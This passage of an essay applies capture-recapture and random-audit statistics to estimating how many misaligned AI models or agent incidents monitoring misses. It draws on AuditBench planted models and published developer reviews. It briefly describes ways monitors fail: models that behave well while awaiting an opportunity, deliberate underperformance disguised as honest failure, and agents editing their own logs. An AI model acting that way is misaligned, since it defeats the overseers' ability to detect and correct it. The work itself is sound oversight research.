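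Pfleeger describes a related rule for software. If testers find all 10 planted faults and no real ones, the rule gives a confidence of 10 / 11, or 91 percent, that the program has no faults. For 98 percent, they would need to plant 49. This confidence is the chance that testing would have exposed a real fault if there was one. Suppose there is one real fault, as hard to find as the planted ones. Testing that continues until all 10 planted faults have turned up will miss the real fault only if it would have been the last of the 11 to appear, which has a chance of 1 in 11. Pfleeger calls the result the probability that the program is free of faults, but that probability also depends on how likely a fault was to begin with.

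### Using planted models to measure dependence

Because the developer knows about every planted model, it can also count those that both channels missed, a number that two overlapping lists always lack. It can then calculate the dependence odds ratio directly.

Suppose a developer plants 40 misaligned models and lets two detection channels examine all of them. The same channels also detect 18 natural cases.

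| | Planted models | Natural cases |
|---|---|---|
| **Both channels detected** | 22 | 8 |
| **Only the first detected** | 6 | 6 |
| **Only the second detected** | 2 | 4 |
| **Neither detected** | 10 | ? |

For the planted models, the odds ratio is (22 × 10) / (6 × 2), or about 18.3. For the natural cases, assuming the channels are independent gives an estimate of 6 × 4 / 8, or 3, missed cases. If the natural cases have the same odds ratio as the planted ones, the channels missed about 18.3 × 3, or 55. The estimated total is then 73 instead of 21.

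The ratio can carry over even if the planted models are easier to detect than the natural ones, as long as detection by one channel multiplies the odds of detection by the other by the same factor in both groups. This requirement on the planted models is less demanding than that of Mills's method, but it can still fail in several ways.

Much of the dependence may arise because some cases are easier to detect than others. If so, the odds ratio changes with the share of easy cases. In the earlier example, half the cases were conspicuous and half were hidden, and the odds ratio was 8.8. With the same detection probabilities, it would be 2.9 if nine in ten cases were conspicuous and 5.7 if nine in ten were hidden. A developer that plants mostly obvious flaws could therefore measure a much lower ratio than the one that applies to natural cases.

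Planted and natural models must also go through both channels in the same way. If the developer withholds natural models that fail a test but still sends planted ones on to log review, the planted models will have a larger overlap for that reason alone, and their ratio will be too high to apply to the natural ones. Reviewers must not know which models are planted, and planted models need the same opportunities to misbehave as natural ones in both channels. If natural models hide their aims from both channels and planted ones don't, the measured ratio will probably be too low.

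Mills's method can be applied to the same planted models. At least one channel detected 30 of the 40, or 75 percent. If that rate applied to natural cases, the total would be 18 / 0.75 = 24, with 6 missed. The other calculation, which uses the same planted models, gives 55 missed. The estimates differ because both channels detected 22 of the 30 planted models found by either, but only 8 of the 18 natural cases. At the planted models' rate, about 13 natural cases would have been on both lists. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in ten, so the counts don't establish whether the planted models were typical of natural cases.

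They can't fix the number missed very precisely either. The variance of the logarithm of the estimate is the sum of the reciprocals of all seven counts:

1/22 + 1/10 + 1/6 + 1/2 + 1/8 + 1/6 + 1/4 = 1.35

This gives a 95 percent interval of about 6 to 540 missed cases. The largest source of uncertainty is that only 2 planted models were detected by the second channel alone. Planting 400 models with the same proportions would narrow the interval to about 12 to 260, and the remaining uncertainty comes from having only 18 natural cases. The exercise is still worthwhile because the odds ratio's interval, about 3 to 107, is enough to reject independence for the planted models and to show that an estimate of 3 missed cases deserves little trust.

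AuditBench was designed to compare tools, but its results contain the kind of data this calculation needs. With ordinary chat alone, the agent identified a planted concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 attempts and a planted tendency to defer to users in 17 of 64. With Petri's summaries, it identified them in 37 and 41 attempts respectively. If the two approaches worked independently within each behaviour, these figures would give an odds ratio of about 0.8 for the two behaviours together, close to the value of 1 that indicates independence. Sheshadri and colleagues picked these two behaviours to illustrate a contrast, so the ratio for all 14 could be quite different. Anyone with the results for each model could check how often two tools fail on the same models.

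### Whether planted models resemble natural ones

The best argument for planting misaligned models is that developers can make them through training, which also produces natural misalignment. A developer can start from its own current model, vary the method and the flaw, and train some of the models to resist detection. It can also put each flaw in a separate copy, so that one flaw can't correct or hide another, as planted errors sometimes did in the Pascal programs. The results for Space also show that an artificial fault doesn't have to look realistic to be about as hard to find as a real one.

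But nobody can yet repeat the Space comparison for AI models, because it needs many confirmed natural cases. Without them, a developer can only argue that its planted models are similar to natural cases, and there are good reasons to doubt this. The AuditBench models are finished models that were given a brief round of extra training. Sheshadri and colleagues cite earlier work in which simple interpretability methods recovered the subject of such training from some document-trained models. A flaw that developed gradually throughout training might leave no such trace. People can also only plant flaws they have thought of, so the planted set leaves out kinds of misalignment that nobody has imagined. And the AuditBench models learned to deny a particular behaviour, which is a much simpler form of concealment than recognising a test and behaving well until it ends.

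Isoda's objection also applies here. A misaligned model already in use has passed the developer's tests, so it is among the misaligned models those tests are worst at detecting. Newly planted models have not been through that selection. A developer can reduce the difference by running the same tests on its planted models first and using only those that pass, much as the people who prepared the Siemens programs discarded faults that were too easy to detect. This makes the planted models harder to detect, though not necessarily for the same reasons as the natural ones.

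A detection rate measured on planted models is more likely to overstate than understate the rate for natural ones, especially those that conceal their aims. Poor results are therefore more informative than good ones. An auditor that misses two-thirds of the planted models is unlikely to do better with models that hide more skilfully, while one that finds every planted model may still miss the more skilful ones. A developer that wants to use planted models to estimate a total should plant several kinds and report the estimate that each kind implies, as with the 12 and 32 above. If the estimates differ widely, their average means little, because it depends on how many models of each kind the developer chose to plant.

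## Auditing a random sample to obtain independence by design

A random audit uses natural cases, so it avoids the risk that planted models don't resemble them. Auditors draw items at random from a complete list, regardless of what other sources have flagged, and examine every item drawn. Because chance alone decides which items they see, their selection is independent of the earlier search.

### Testing after the volunteers have gone

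Epidemiologists call this kind of random audit an anchor stream design. *A Design and Analytic Strategy for Monitoring Disease Positivity and Case Characteristics* (Lyles, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes a retirement community that offers voluntary disease tests on Monday mornings. Residents who feel ill are more likely to come, so the results are weak evidence about everyone else. When the session closes, staff draw a random sample from the full list of residents and test everyone in it who hasn't already been tested that day.

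If the sample includes one resident in five, chosen at random, it will include on average a fifth of the cases that the morning session found and a fifth of those it missed. The dependence odds ratio is therefore 1, however biased the session was, because selection for the sample doesn't depend on who came to the session or why.

The sample has to be drawn after the session because people who know they were selected might change whether they attend. Suppose 50 residents are infected and the session would normally find 20 of them. The sample would include 10 of the 50, of whom 4 would have come to the session. If residents learned of their selection in advance, 2 of those 4 might skip the session and wait for the later test. The session would then find 18 cases and the sample would find 8 new ones. Since each new case represents five, the estimate would be 18 + 8 × 5 = 58 instead of 50.

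Lyles and colleagues set three more conditions. Staff must be able to link both sets of results to individuals, almost nobody in the sample may refuse or be unreachable, and the test must be free of errors. The last two matter because random selection makes being chosen for the sample independent, but not being detected. If the people who avoid the session also refuse the later test, or if both tests miss the same infections, the two sets of detections are still dependent.

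The Lincoln-Petersen formula is valid under this design, but the staff also know something that it has to estimate, namely the sampling rate. They can use the rate directly:

total cases = cases the first source found + new cases in the sample / sampling rate

Doerfler, Mao and colleagues (2025), in *Refining capture-recapture methods to estimate case counts in a finite population setting*, compared a close variant of this formula with two alternatives in simulated populations of 10,000 people. With 1,000 cases and a sample of one person in four, all three methods were right on average. The standard deviation of the estimates was 42 for the variant, 52 for the random sample alone and 70 for Chapman's formula.

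### Cancer recurrences in Atlanta

*Tailoring Capture-Recapture Methods to Estimate Registry-Based Case Counts* (Ge, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) applied the design to 1,029 breast cancer patients who had their first surgery at five hospitals in the Atlanta area. Hospitals had reported 83 recurrences to the state cancer registry. On 1 May 2022 the researchers drew a random sample of 200 patients, and trained staff reviewed their medical records.

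| | Recurrence confirmed | No recurrence |
|---|---|---|
| **Hospital had reported one** | 14 | 3 |
| **No report** | 17 | 166 |

The top row shows that 14 of the 17 sampled reports, or 82 percent, were correct. At that rate, about 68 of all 83 reports were real recurrences. The hospitals had reported nothing for the other 946 patients. The sample included 183 of these patients, 17 of whom had recurrences, so each of those 17 represents 946 / 183, or about 5.2. That adds 88 recurrences, for a total of 156 with a 95 percent interval of 119 to 199. Chapman's formula gives 178 because it treats every report as correct.

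Doerfler and colleagues refined the analysis in 2025 by using only hospital reports that registry staff had checked. This left 64 recurrences on the first list, and 19 of the recurrences in the sample were not on that list. Their estimate is 64 + 19 × 965 / 188, or 161.5. They also applied a finite population correction, because the staff had already examined a fifth of the patients and only the rest were uncertain. This narrowed the interval from 124–213 to 130–204. By this estimate, the checked reports covered only about 40 percent of recurrences.

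The sample alone gives 31 × 1,029 / 200, or 159.5, which agrees with both estimates. But all three depend on the same record review, so they would all be too low if the review missed recurrences. The review was sometimes inconsistent. Staff had already confirmed recurrences in 15 of the sampled patients from hospital reports under the same protocol, and the second review rejected 3 of those recurrences.

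### A million agent transcripts

Suppose a company's AI agents produce 1,000,000 transcripts in a year. Monitoring flags 200 incidents, and people confirm all of them. Auditors then examine a random sample of 20,000 transcripts and find 10 incidents, including 4 that monitoring had already flagged.

The Lincoln-Petersen estimate is 200 × 10 / 4, or 500. The anchor stream formula gives the same total. The auditors examined one transcript in 50, so the 6 new incidents represent 300 that monitoring missed, and adding the 200 it flagged gives 500.

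The two estimates agree only because the sample happened to include exactly 2 percent of the flagged incidents. Lincoln-Petersen estimates the sampling rate from the overlap, so chance variation in the overlap changes its result even when the number of new incidents stays at 6.

| Flagged incidents in the sample | Lincoln-Petersen | Using the known sampling rate |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 800 | 500 |
| 3 | 600 | 500 |
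| 4 | 500 | 500 |
| 5 | 440 | 500 |
| 6 | 400 | 500 |

The overlap would be 2 or fewer, or 6 or more, about 45 percent of the time. When the estimate uses the known rate, only the number of new incidents can vary by chance. Finding 6 is consistent with an average of anywhere from 2.2 to 13.1, so monitoring missed between about 110 and 650 incidents, and the total is between about 310 and 850. The ratio-scale interval for the Lincoln-Petersen estimate is wider, from about 290 to 1,160.

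A symmetrical interval would be misleading with so few cases found. In one simulation by Lyles and colleagues, with 25 cases among 500 people and a 10 percent sample, symmetrical intervals around their recommended estimate contained the true number only 85 percent of the time.

The variance formula that Lyles and colleagues give for the simple estimate can also help to plan an audit. If monitoring missed M incidents and the company wants a standard error of S, rearranging the formula gives:

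sampling rate = M / (M + S²)

With 300 missed incidents, the audit of 20,000 transcripts has a standard error of about 121 incidents. Reducing the standard error to 50 would take about 107,000 transcripts, and reducing it to 30 would take 250,000.

Choosing transcripts more cleverly can reduce the amount of auditing needed. *Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026), a guide to reading AI transcripts, recommends sampling rare but important categories at a higher rate. Doerfler and colleagues note that their method still works if the analyst estimates each category separately and adds the results. Suppose 50,000 of the million transcripts come from agents with internet access, and these contain 240 of the 300 missed incidents. Auditing 10,000 of them and 10,000 of the rest would reduce the standard error from 121 to about 81. If the company had guessed wrong and the group contained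 only 60 of the missed incidents, the standard error would rise to about 151, though the estimate would still be right on average.

The first source can include several channels. Ge and colleagues suggest merging all the existing sources into one list and comparing it with the random sample. A company could therefore combine tests, log monitoring and complaints, as long as it could match each incident to its transcript. Referrals between these channels, or judge models they share, would not bias the estimate, because it doesn't use the overlap between them. The company would still need to remove false alarms. In a simulation by Ge and colleagues where only a third of the flags were correct, the combined estimate was hardly more precise than one from the sample alone.

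### When the audit finds nothing

If the million transcripts contain k incidents, the chance that a random 2 percent sample misses them all is about 0.98 to the power k, which falls below 5 percent only when k reaches about 150. So if an audit of 20,000 transcripts finds no incidents, we can conclude with 95 percent confidence only that the million contain fewer than about 150.

| Transcripts audited, no incidents found | Incidents the million could still contain |
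|---|---|
| 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| 20,000 | about 150 |
| 100,000 | 28 |
| 500,000 | 4 |

Ruling out a single incident with the same confidence would mean auditing 950,000 transcripts. Random audits are therefore good at measuring common misbehaviour but poor at finding a rare catastrophe. They also take a lot of labour. At ten minutes each, 20,000 transcripts would take about 3,300 hours, or roughly two years of one person's work.

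### When auditors miss incidents

If auditors recognise only 70 percent of incidents, the estimate is too low. The 6 new incidents they found would imply 6 / 0.7, or about 8.6, in the sample, so monitoring would have missed about 430 incidents overall instead of 300. The interval would run from about 160 to 930, without including any uncertainty in the 70 percent figure.

Lincoln-Petersen is more robust when auditors miss incidents. If they miss flagged and unflagged incidents equally often, the overlap and the number of new finds shrink in the same proportion, so the estimate is unchanged on average. The anchor stream formula is more precise partly because it assumes that auditors recognise every incident they are shown.

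The company can check that assumption using flagged incidents that fall into the sample. If the sample contains 5 flagged incidents and auditors who don't know about the flags recognise 4, they have recognised 80 percent. Five is too few for a reliable rate, and flagged incidents are probably easier to recognise than the ones monitoring missed. The company can test auditors on more cases by planting them, if the planted cases are realistic enough.

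False alarms matter too when incidents are rare. Ge, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Utilizing a Capture-Recapture Strategy to Accelerate Infectious Disease Surveillance*, use a standard correction for imperfect tests:

true share = (share testing positive + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

Sensitivity is the share of real cases that a test detects, and specificity is the share of non-cases that it clears. Suppose auditors have a sensitivity of 70 percent and wrongly report one ordinary transcript in 10,000. About 2 of the 6 new finds would then be false. The other 4 would represent 4 / 0.7 × 50, or about 286 missed incidents. If auditors wrongly reported one transcript in 1,000, they would produce about 20 false alarms, more than all the incidents they found. Each find is worth a second review because there are so few to check.

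No correction can account for misalignment that leaves no trace in the transcripts. A model might behave well while it waits for a better opportunity, or deliberately do poor work that looks like an honest failure. A random sample would include these transcripts as often as any others, but auditors would see nothing wrong in them.

### What an organisation would need

The log must be complete, because auditors can't sample a transcript that nobody kept. According to SecurityWeek's *Widened Scan Turns Up Fourth Rogue Claude Cyber Incident*, Anthropic's July 2026 review of its cybersecurity tests missed a separate batch of affected transcripts, and the company later disclosed a fourth incident, from January. Even a random sample of the transcripts in that review could not have included any from the missed batch.

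The log should also cover activity that no monitor examines. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, reports that the company had extended its after-the-fact monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, so some use remained unmonitored. A random audit can include this activity if the company records it. Agents that can edit or delete their own records would undermine the audit, so the company needs to protect the log from them.

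Someone outside the monitoring team should draw the sample after monitoring has finished. Suppose the team normally catches 40 percent of incidents but knows which transcripts the auditors will read and examines those more closely. In a 1-in-50 sample containing 10 incidents, it might flag 8 instead of 4. Auditors would find only 2 new ones, and the estimated total would fall from 500 to 204 + 2 × 50, or 304. The company could prevent this by finalizing the lists of transcripts and flags before an outside party chooses the random numbers used to draw the sample.

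Auditors should not know which transcripts monitoring flagged. If they did, they might skim the unflagged ones and agree too readily with the flags. Lyles and colleagues allow the sample to exclude people the first source has already tested, which saves work. An AI company could likewise exclude flagged transcripts, but it could not then check how many known incidents its auditors recognise.

Monitors and auditors also need the same fixed definition of an incident. If auditors counted three borderline transcripts that monitoring was never meant to flag, the estimate of missed incidents would rise from 300 to 450. The definition must also cover how to count an incident that spans many transcripts. An attack spread over 50 transcripts has a 64 percent chance of appearing in a 2 percent sample, compared with 2 percent for an incident in a single transcript. Counting each sampled attack of this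 kind as 50 would therefore overstate their number. The company can avoid this by counting affected transcripts instead of attacks, or by weighting each attack according to its chance of selection.

### Reviews that developers have published

Three large reviews by AI developers took other approaches, though one included a small random sample.

OpenAI used a monitor to check its internal coding agents for five months. SecurityBrief New Zealand reports that the monitor covered tens of millions of agent runs and raised about 1,000 moderate alerts, many from deliberate tests, and no alerts at the highest level. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had reported separately, as well as others they had not reported. But employees probably report the most conspicuous cases, so their reports can't replace a random sample of the runs the monitor did not flag.

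Anthropic reviewed contractors' conversations after discovering that its filters for biological weapons content had been off. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, a Claude model checked every human message from the period and flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams and 378 from deliberate attempts to provoke bad behaviour, leaving 62 others. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 of the 378, and found no clearly concerning misuse. The 378 could still include about 34 cases even though the sample of 30 contained none. The sample was drawn only from flagged transcripts, so it can't show how much misuse the model failed to flag.

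In the largest review, which followed the discovery of the fourth cybersecurity incident, Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts (The Next Web, *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*). It first searched them for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million that this search selected. The scan found the four known incidents again and no others of similar or worse severity.

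Scanning every transcript removes sampling error, and it suits incidents this rare. A random sample of one million of those transcripts would have had only a 0.2 percent chance of including any particular incident. But the scan's detection probability is uncertain. It found all four known incidents, which supports a detection rate of at least 47 percent, and only for incidents like those four.

Checking a random sample of the roughly 472 million transcripts that the first search set aside could show whether that search missed anything. If people read 20,000 of them and found nothing, up to about 70,000 affected transcripts could remain. If Claude read another 9.2 million at random and found nothing, the limit would fall to about 150, but only for incidents that Claude can recognise.
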